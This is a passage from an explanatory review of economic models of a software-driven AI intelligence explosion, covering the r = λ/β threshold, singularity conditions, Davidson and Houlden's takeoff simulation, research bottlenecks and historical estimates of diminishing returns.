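where the constant c includes δ and the amount of compute. This is the earlier equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when p is above 1, which means when λ is larger than β. Dividing both by β gives the usual form of the condition:

r = λ/β > 1

The two forms are easy to confuse because Ord writes r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r cross 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they can differ widely. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.3. From here on, r means the ratio λ/β.

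*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a practical meaning for the ratio r. When technology grows at a steady rate, the extra research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which happens only if A grows r times as fast as research effort. If software quality has grown by 15% a year while research effort grew by 10%, r is 1.5. After full automation, research effort grows as fast as A. If r is above 1, that is more than enough to keep growth steady, so growth speeds up. The derivation is exact only while growth is steady, and it might not stay steady in a self-improvement loop.

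Substituting AI for people is exact if A measures how efficiently a given system runs, but less secure if A measures how capable the system is. For the second case, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. They note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, in which case better systems would help more than the equation allows. Ord similarly argues that the standard model describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers multiply without becoming more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI developers could improve intelligence as well.

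### Nine doublings in seventeen months

In the supplement to their article, Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from past data on three areas of AI research. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes about 76% as long as the one before. A has to double about 8.5 times for the growth rate to rise tenfold. They round this up to nine and assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time of training efficiency.

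| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Software quality (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 |
| All later doublings | 1.7 in total | 19.0 | infinite |

Progress is therefore more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) repeat the sum and find that the vertical asymptote lies at 19.0 months, less than two months after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues do not treat the asymptote as a prediction, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

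The 17 months begin once AI does all the research. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump when millions of AI researchers join a staff of thousands. It also leaves out shortages of compute and data.

The result is sensitive to r, for which the central estimates in the three areas of research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If β stays at 1.01, the same arithmetic gives a tenfold speed-up after about 31 months with r = 1.2 and 9 months with r = 1.9. With r = 1.1, it takes five years.

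The ratio r alone doesn't determine the timing, because how long each doubling takes depends on the difference between λ and β. The example uses λ = 1.40, above the maximum of 1 in Jones's account, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

### Chance and uncertainty in the date

Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times, and more often as capability rises, which is closer to how real progress happens. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the singularity now has a range of possible dates. If each improvement doubles A and the other numbers match the example above, the singularity still arrives after 19.0 months on average, but the middle 90% of outcomes run from about 10 to 32 months.

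This range does not narrow in relative terms as the singularity approaches. When doublings take about a month on average, the time left is between roughly two and seven months, even for someone who knows λ and β exactly. Li and colleagues calculate that if a response takes twelve months to prepare, people would have to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready. The example begins with a doubling of 4.5 months, so under these assumptions it would already be too late for that chance on the first day of full automation.

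Nobody knows λ and β exactly, and this adds a different kind of uncertainty. For one area of research, the 90% interval for r runs from 0.727 to 2.094. Li and colleagues fit an illustrative probability curve to this interval and find a 74% chance that r is above 1. In half of the cases where r is above 1, the smooth model reaches its asymptote within about 17 months, but it takes more than five years in 15% of them and more than ten years in 7%. The average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 put the asymptote extremely far off, so a forecast that reports only an average can mislead.

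### Acceleration without an asymptote

With a power of A on the right-hand side, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

in which the growth rate is log A, so it keeps rising without limit. But it rises too slowly to produce an asymptote, and A grows as an exponential of an exponential. If A starts at 2.7, it reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and about 530 million after three. It is finite at every date.

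A general test separates growth that reaches a singularity from growth that does not. Each small step in A takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by the current speed. If the times for all the steps from the starting level to infinity add up to a finite total, there is a singularity. The total is infinite when the speed is A log A, but finite when it is A(log A)².

Ord suggests that A log A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to log A, because they learn a little from each other. Their total output is then proportional to A log A. Duplicated work could easily break this relationship, so such growth would be an unlikely special case in a smooth model, but it becomes the normal case once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

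### Improvement in rounds

The smooth equations let each tiny gain speed up research the instant it occurs, but an AI company works in rounds, training one model after another. Ord therefore writes the loop as a series of steps:

A after the next round = A now + f(A)

where f(A) is the gain that a system of level A can produce. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite, however steeply f rises.

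Growth can still be extremely fast. For example, f(A) = A² gives a singularity in the smooth equation. In discrete rounds starting from A = 1, the first four raise A to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and the fifth raises it above 3 million. At three months a round, the five rounds take fifteen months.

Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a smooth equation in which AI researchers improve only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity. With r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a system a thousand times better than at the start would be about a million times better some six months later. The proof does not cover a loop that also has a second, instantaneous feedback.

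A singularity is possible again if the rounds themselves become shorter. Ord's singularity theorem states that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds, added together without end, have a finite sum. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many steps.
- The gains from all the rounds, added together without end, have no upper limit.

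Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … meet the Zeno condition because their sum never exceeds 2. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, however large the factor by which A grows each time. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, gains as small as 1/n are enough. Ord concludes that shorter generations drive growth towards an asymptote more than bigger gains do.

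### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Older models of how computers get faster explicitly make each round shorter than the last. Yudkowsky's 1996 example, with doublings after two years, then one year, then half a year and so on, meets the Zeno condition. Ord credits the same series to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher.

Solomonoff's own model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is more detailed. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and would halve faster in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. He also assumed that society spends a constant amount each year on adding artificial ones. If one year's spending at initial prices buys computers equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a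 hundredth it takes 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount.

He warned that infinities usually mean the equations no longer hold. He also noted that costs had kept falling only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies. He thought the scientific community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years, and compared the result to giving people a century of inventions in a single year.

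Moravec gave a shorter version in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their own speed, there is a singularity. According to Ord, Moravec later found that a singularity does not require speeds to grow exponentially from one generation to the next. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the times for all the generations add up to about 1.6 times the first. If it is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

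Like Yudkowsky's example, all these models assume that faster thinking shortens the whole round, which is not true of chip-making. Training a model comes closer to fitting the assumption, because better algorithms can shorten it, but Ord expects training time to reach a minimum too.

### How many researchers can work at once

In Jones's equation, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. The economist Phil Trammell considers this implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements, often several times over. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds a limit on how much research effort people or machines can usefully combine at once. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams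 of AI agents, raise this limit.

After full automation, the outcome depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard result holds and r above 1 means an explosion.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

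These cases cannot be distinguished using historical data on r, because past research effort grew too slowly for the limit to matter much. AI might raise the limit sharply at first, since new copies need no training and can share all their notes. Trammell expects automated research to accelerate innovation greatly in any case. Under his argument, an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs.

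### Floors, ceilings and phases

Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a floor. Some loops are very short. An AI may take only seconds to rewrite the software tools around itself, for example, but such changes soon run out unless the model itself improves. Training methods improve over months, and replacing the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips would take decades.

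If each round multiplies A by a fixed factor, a floor on generation time leads to exponential growth. Ord therefore considers the following course plausible:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at roughly today's pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds become shorter, so the growth rate climbs. Only in this phase is growth faster than exponential.
3. The rounds can get no shorter, and A grows exponentially at a much higher, machine-driven rate.
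4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Adding a term to the exponential equation produces the last phase:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

While A is far below K, the second term is negligible. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops, which gives an S-shaped curve.

The ceiling might come from the physical limits of computing, but it could also be much lower. Progress could stop at the best possible design for silicon chips or neural networks, even if there are better ways to compute or think. Training data may lack information about some subjects, especially knowledge that people never put into words. The first AI in the series may also have flaws that its successors inherit. Two intelligence explosions could therefore stop at different levels, and neither would necessarily produce a perfect reasoner. Chan and colleagues note that r in the standard model must eventually fall below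 1.

A company could also weaken the loop by giving AI researchers other work, such as safety research. Li and colleagues calculate that, in the smooth model, moving a fixed share of them to such work delays the singularity but does not prevent it. To reduce growth to an exponential, the share would have to rise with capability. With the values of λ and β used above, it would have to reach 47% when A is ten times its starting level and 85% when A is a thousand times its starting level.

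A fast takeoff is still possible. A singularity is a stricter condition than a hard takeoff, and a hundredfold or even a millionfold rise could happen within a year without approaching an asymptote. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

### What A measures

Using the equations requires a number for A, and researchers have not agreed on one. Chan and colleagues would like A to combine efficiency with capability but find no clear way to weigh one against the other. Existing estimates of r are based on the efficiency of training, while how many AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running a trained system. Nobody knows whether r is the same for both.

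The choice of scale can also change the shape of the curve, as with Elo ratings in chess. Ord points out that a singularity is still a singularity on a logarithmic scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Researchers would therefore not need to choose between the two scales to detect one.

Other changes of scale do remove a singularity. Suppose A is the average time a system works on certain tasks before making a mistake. If A goes to infinity on some date, the system's reliability at those tasks reaches 100% on that date. This is possible, and the system need not be good at anything else. Ord sees the same weakness in the time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is based on how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that an AI can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would perform perfectly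 on tasks of that kind, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new examples.

### Detecting acceleration in data

Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on how the loop behaves at every future level of A, but data cover only the levels AI has already reached. Ord concludes that measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a coming explosion unless one assumes a formula in advance. He gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. This growth is accelerating, but it never reaches a vertical asymptote if the pattern continues. He still counts measured returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion, and recommends tracking generation times as well.

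Current speed is also a poor indicator of whether the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a delay and finds that plentiful compute and human effort can produce fast progress even below the threshold at which the loop becomes self-sustaining. Above the threshold, the loop may at first amplify itself so slowly that it looks like ordinary acceleration.

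Li and colleagues calculate how long an ideal observer would need to tell accelerating growth from steady growth. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the initial pace and the size of the acceleration to look for. If each improvement doubles A, their formula implies that the observer needs about eight improvements to limit the chance of error to 5%. By then, only about two of the expected 19 months remain. If each improvement adds 5%, the observer needs about 45 improvements, but more than 40% of the time remains. Real observers have less complete records, but they may have evidence that the calculation leaves out.

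A hyperbola can fit a long record of data and still give a wrong forecast. The 1960 population model that Thorstad cites was a hyperbola fitted to two thousand years of data. According to Li and colleagues, it predicted that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Writing a month before that date, they noted that the population was still finite.

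## Models of how large and how long a software-driven explosion would be

The growth equations give the conditions under which a loop speeds up, but they contain no figures for a real company. Forecasting the size of a software-driven explosion also requires estimates of how much research AI systems could do, how much further software can improve, and which parts of the work would delay the rest.

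### How many AI researchers a company could run

The estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers depends on how many tokens a day's research takes. Chan and colleagues allow for 50,000 to 5 million tokens, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading AI companies employ.

The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need only as much compute per token as today's models. If it needed a hundred times as much, the central figure would fall to 200,000. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would devote all of its hardware for running models to research, leaving none for customers. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though part of the drop comes from cheaper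 hardware. They expect that even the present pace of efficiency gains would enlarge an automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's own model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Greater efficiency acts like adding more automated researchers, but it doesn't help with tasks that AI can't yet do. Likewise, the token calculation describes a full research staff only if AI can do every part of the job.

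### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The most detailed attempt to estimate how fast such a workforce would make progress comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated how fast and how far progress would go.

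Their simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much research labour. For a staff of 1,000, that equals 900,000 people, fewer than the low end of Chan and colleagues' range. The company's compute stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or to understand the results. Davidson and Houlden drew values for four inputs at random, many times over, from these ranges:

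| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left for software to improve, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain in pace from doubling the number of researchers | 11% | 23% | 52% |

In a simple version of Davidson and Houlden's model, 900 times as much research labour initially makes progress only 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same computers. Making each researcher 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 5.5, because faster thinking involves no duplication. Five AI researchers whom Davidson and Houlden cite gave guesses equivalent to a factor of 10, or 28 when they considered each source of speed-up separately. Davidson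 and Houlden used 8 as their middle value, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

**Returns to research.** Their r is lower than the ratio λ/β because compute for experiments stays fixed and they attribute only half of software progress to thinking. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to 4 to allow for more capable models and better post-training, and then lower it to 1.2 to allow for fixed hardware and for returns that worsen as software improves. Most of these adjustments are judgements, and small changes to them matter. For example, they double r to allow for gains in capability, but small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7. Changing only that factor gives an r of about 1.0, at which progress neither accelerates nor slows.

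Software can't improve forever, so in the simulation r falls steadily and reaches zero at a ceiling. To estimate this ceiling, Davidson and Houlden compare AI with human learning. They put a person's lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ calculations and assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸, a gap of four orders of magnitude. They widen this to between two and six, then add another four to ten orders of magnitude for ways software could improve on the brain. The largest of these improvements comes from longer training. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years, whereas a common rule for language models is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If that rule held for brains, a well-trained network could match a brain with tens of thousands of times less compute.

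Effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. The documented gains are far smaller. Davidson and Houlden cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which reports that training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, became a hundred times more efficient in three years, and which found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. Davidson and Houlden consider the ceiling the most uncertain of their inputs.

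### Years of progress in a single year

The simulation gives these chances of compressing several years of AI progress into a short period:

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute. The simulation holds compute fixed, so three years of total progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, GPT-2 came three years before the first ChatGPT, which came three years before OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

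Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm. The last conclusion follows directly from their inputs, because even the highest setting leaves room for only 16 years of progress at the current pace, so no run of the simulation could produce 30 years of progress in one year.

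The initial speed-up matters more to these results than the feedback loop does. A steady sixfold speed-up would be enough to fit three years of progress into one, and a steady twentyfold speed-up would be enough to fit in ten. The model assumes an initial speed-up between 2 and 32, with every doubling equally likely, which gives a 60% chance of at least six and a 17% chance of at least twenty. The full simulation, which includes the feedback loop, gives 57% and 18%. Feedback makes some runs accelerate and others slow down, but it barely changes the odds. The first assumption to question is therefore the size of the jump on the day of full automation, which rests on a few researchers' guesses and a simple formula.

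In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30%. Davidson and Houlden attribute this to the higher r and higher ceiling they used for the earlier starting point.

### What faster thinking cannot speed up

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the law to research. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast, then

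overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the work as a whole gets done only about 65% faster. If it makes 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the whole gets done about 9 times as fast. That is close to the maximum of 10 times, since the remaining 10% still takes as long as before.

The maximum speedup rises steeply as the share of work that isn't automated shrinks. It is 100-fold when 99% of the work is automated and 1,000-fold at 99.9%. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong objection to an explosion if AI remains unable to do some tasks, but a weaker one if automation keeps spreading.

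Davidson and Houlden's formula has no such ceiling on the speed of progress. They assume that researchers can always make up for scarce compute by thinking more, for instance by designing better experiments, and they acknowledge that this assumption is important. With their middle values, making every researcher 100 times as fast makes progress 10 times as fast, and making them 10,000 times as fast makes it 100 times as fast. If a tenth of the time went to experiments that thinking can't shorten, progress would never get beyond 10 times as fast, however fast the researchers were.

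A bottleneck can also end an acceleration that has already begun. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of two necessary processes that initially use equal amounts of computing power, where AI improves only one of them. Reducing that process's computing use to zero doubles overall efficiency, but no further gain is possible, so the paper calls this a "growth spurt". It predicts that AI will help most where checking an answer takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network. Some of the easier improvements are also limited. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

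Data may be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In coding and mathematics, developers can partly make up for this by training models on the models' own attempts, since a program can check the results. AI research has some of the same advantage, since a system can test a change and measure whether it helped. Biology often requires slower and more expensive tests. In an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought considers the objection that AI would need millions of recordings of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The author doubts that this or other data shortages would stop an explosion from accelerating. The case for that view is strongest in AI research, so progress there could accelerate well before AI becomes competent at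 most other work.

### Dividing the work among millions

In the standard models, adding researchers speeds up progress less than proportionally because they duplicate some of each other's work. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, 10,000 times as many researchers working at ordinary speed would make software progress about 16 times as fast. Trammell adds a limit on how much research effort a workforce can usefully combine at once, which could reduce the speedup further.

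He points out that research differs from ordinary production. A company that doubles its factories can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced no more than one team would. Better coordination software can raise the limit, but improving that software is also a research problem.

AI researchers can share their notes and, unlike human researchers, presumably won't leave to found rival companies. But at present they are too similar to one another. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, because copies of one mind tend to make the same mistakes. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

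To measure the limit, he proposes giving the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time, and recording when extra agents begin to repeat each other's work. Researchers would need to separate this duplication from the growing difficulty of the problem. Until someone runs this test, estimates of a workforce in the millions don't show how many of those agents would contribute anything.

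### Why training takes time

Some work can't be divided among more computers. Each step in training a network starts from the numbers the previous step produced. More chips can process more examples within a step, or run more experiments side by side, but they can't start a step before the previous one has finished. Trammell calls the length of this sequence the serial depth of an experiment, and says only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten it.

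With training runs of three months, a company can train at most four generations in sequence in a year, however many researchers it has. Chan and colleagues list two ways round this limit:

- The company can keep improving one model through post-training, without starting again from scratch.
- It can use a gain in training efficiency to finish sooner. If efficiency doubles, the same model takes half as long to train.

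Shortening training uses up efficiency gains that could otherwise have made the model better. Cutting a run from 96 days to 6, for example, takes a sixteenfold gain in efficiency and produces a model no more capable than before. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either method can go.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that retraining would slow an explosion without preventing it. Suppose that software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled. If training time must also halve each time the pace doubles, software has to double six times. When Davidson and Houlden added this requirement to their simulation, the results hardly changed.

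The delay from retraining is larger if training runs are still long when the explosion begins. Davidson's spreadsheet model in the retraining note found that if the first run takes 100 days, the explosion lasts about three times as long, and more than ten months unless the other settings are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion lasts about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. This counts against the faster results of the main simulation. Four months is time for little more than one 100-day run, so three years of progress in that time would have to come almost entirely from post-training and much shorter runs.

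### Feedback through chips and the economy

These limits apply to software running on a fixed stock of chips. If AI also improves chips or earns money to buy more of them, a software loop too weak to accelerate by itself may then accelerate. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors in which progress or automation in one makes research in the others more productive.

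The links matter because two feedback loops that could not accelerate alone can accelerate together. As a made-up example, suppose that 10% better software raises the speed of software progress by 8%. This is too little for acceleration, which requires the speed to rise by a larger percentage than the level of technology does. Now suppose that 10% better chips raise the speed of software progress by another 3%, and that chip progress speeds up by 8% from 10% better chips and by 3% from 10% better software. When software and chips both improve by 10%, progress in each speeds up by 11%, which is enough for acceleration.

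Better AI also raises economic output, which pays for more research and chips, creating another feedback loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth accelerates if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. This kind of growth is steepest near the end, so much of the rise could still happen within months. Tasks that resist automation do not prevent this result if automation advances fast enough. The same condition weakens the objection from Amdahl's law, but nobody has measured whether AI research will meet it.

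Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each feedback loop would sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Because the hardware loops are slower, an eventual explosion is more likely than a sudden one.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

The models so far mostly describe what would follow full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether AI progress would accelerate today if the number of people, the stock of chips and every other outside input stopped growing. The answer depends on the product of three quantities: how much efficiency improves with more research effort, how much capability improves with efficiency, and how much research effort improves with capability. If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining,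 at least for a time.

The paper estimates the return to research effort at 1, because training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those points would have to roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

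The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which averages 9% per point. An average of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The fourfold figure is also very likely too high, according to the paper, and labour is only one input to research.

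By this comparison, the loop was probably not self-sustaining on average over that period, but the margin is small. According to the paper, the benefit of each point is probably rising, which an average would hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19%, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate cited in the paper, which includes every stage of training, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the other values unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the reported 9%.

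Even a self-sustaining loop might produce only a narrow explosion. The loop requires AI to keep getting better at improving algorithms, and the paper shows that this could happen without a matching acceleration in the abilities most of the economy depends on. AI might solve long-standing problems in mathematics and make rapid progress in software while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. Those narrow gains could later spread if, for example, AI discovered a way for models to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

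## What past research data say about diminishing returns and computing limits

Every forecast of a software-driven explosion needs a value for r. Economists estimate r from historical records by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research behind it. For AI, both rates are uncertain, and most past progress came while companies were also buying far more compute.

### Harder ideas in other industries

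In the best-known study of this kind, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results in fields including computer chips, farming and medicine. They found that ideas get harder to find, so the same rate of progress took more and more research. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

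This result does not rule out an intelligence explosion. It shows only that a research staff of fixed size would make slower and slower progress, whereas in an explosion the staff would grow with the technology. Over those four decades, transistor counts doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers doubled only a little more than four times. That puts r for chips at roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1.

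The figure for chips doesn't apply directly to AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. In a software-driven explosion only the labour grows, so the relevant r is lower.

### Estimates for three fields of AI

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) applied the method to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. They measured research labour by the volume of published work, which Chan and colleagues describe as the number of distinct authors publishing in each field. They measured output by the average rate at which training became more efficient, then looked for the values of λ and β in Jones's equation that best fit both sets of data.

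The worked example in which progress speeds up tenfold in 17 months uses their central estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% credible interval, the range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, runs from 1.07 to 3.21. In the other two fields it runs from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1. Doubling all past research effort would make software only 30% more efficient if r is 0.38, but more than six times as efficient if r is 2.71.

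These intervals don't account for measurement errors. Counting authors in one field misses useful work done in another. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a way of passing signals around the layers of a network, which owe much to computer vision research. A wider count would include such work but also many papers unrelated to language. Chan and colleagues note that the error could push r in either direction, depending on whether the number of missing researchers grew faster or more slowly than the number counted.

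The output measure is also limited, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of efficiency gains and had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. That makes it hard to detect whether returns were getting worse over time.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, using figures from OpenAI since late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting compute at two-thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, gives growth in total research effort of about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r is 0.96. This method leaves out outside researchers whose ideas OpenAI used. If outside research grew more slowly, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, the true r is higher.

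A halt in compute growth would be a more serious problem. If compute makes up two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises total effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain the feedback loop. The evidence for an explosion therefore depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for extra compute, which the publication records cannot show.

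### Software gains that depend on scale

Compute also affects the output side of the calculation, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. An earlier study that Ho co-wrote estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

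Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most single changes saved less than half the compute. The separate gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the improvements combined gave only 7.9-fold because they partly overlapped. Even after adding other studies' estimates for changes they had not tested, including better data, they could explain a gain of only about 76-fold at small scale.

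The rest of the explanation is mainly the switch from LSTMs, the networks that dominated language research before 2017, to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a gain of about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data multiplies that by another 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold, of which the switch to transformers and the better rule account for 88% on a logarithmic scale.

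The extrapolation is long, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and leading models have many billions. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. They also didn't test improvements made after 2023, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. But the experiments give good reason to doubt that the 22,000-fold gain was available to everyone, whatever the size of their computers.

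They also show a problem with the measure. Suppose a company trains the same modern design every year, changing only the amount of compute. Its algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A historical estimate of researchers' contribution to r can therefore include gains that came from buying more chips.

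*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several estimates of how fast training efficiency grows. If research effort triples every year, as that paper assumes, they imply very different values of r:

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
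| All stages of training | 10-fold | 2.1 |

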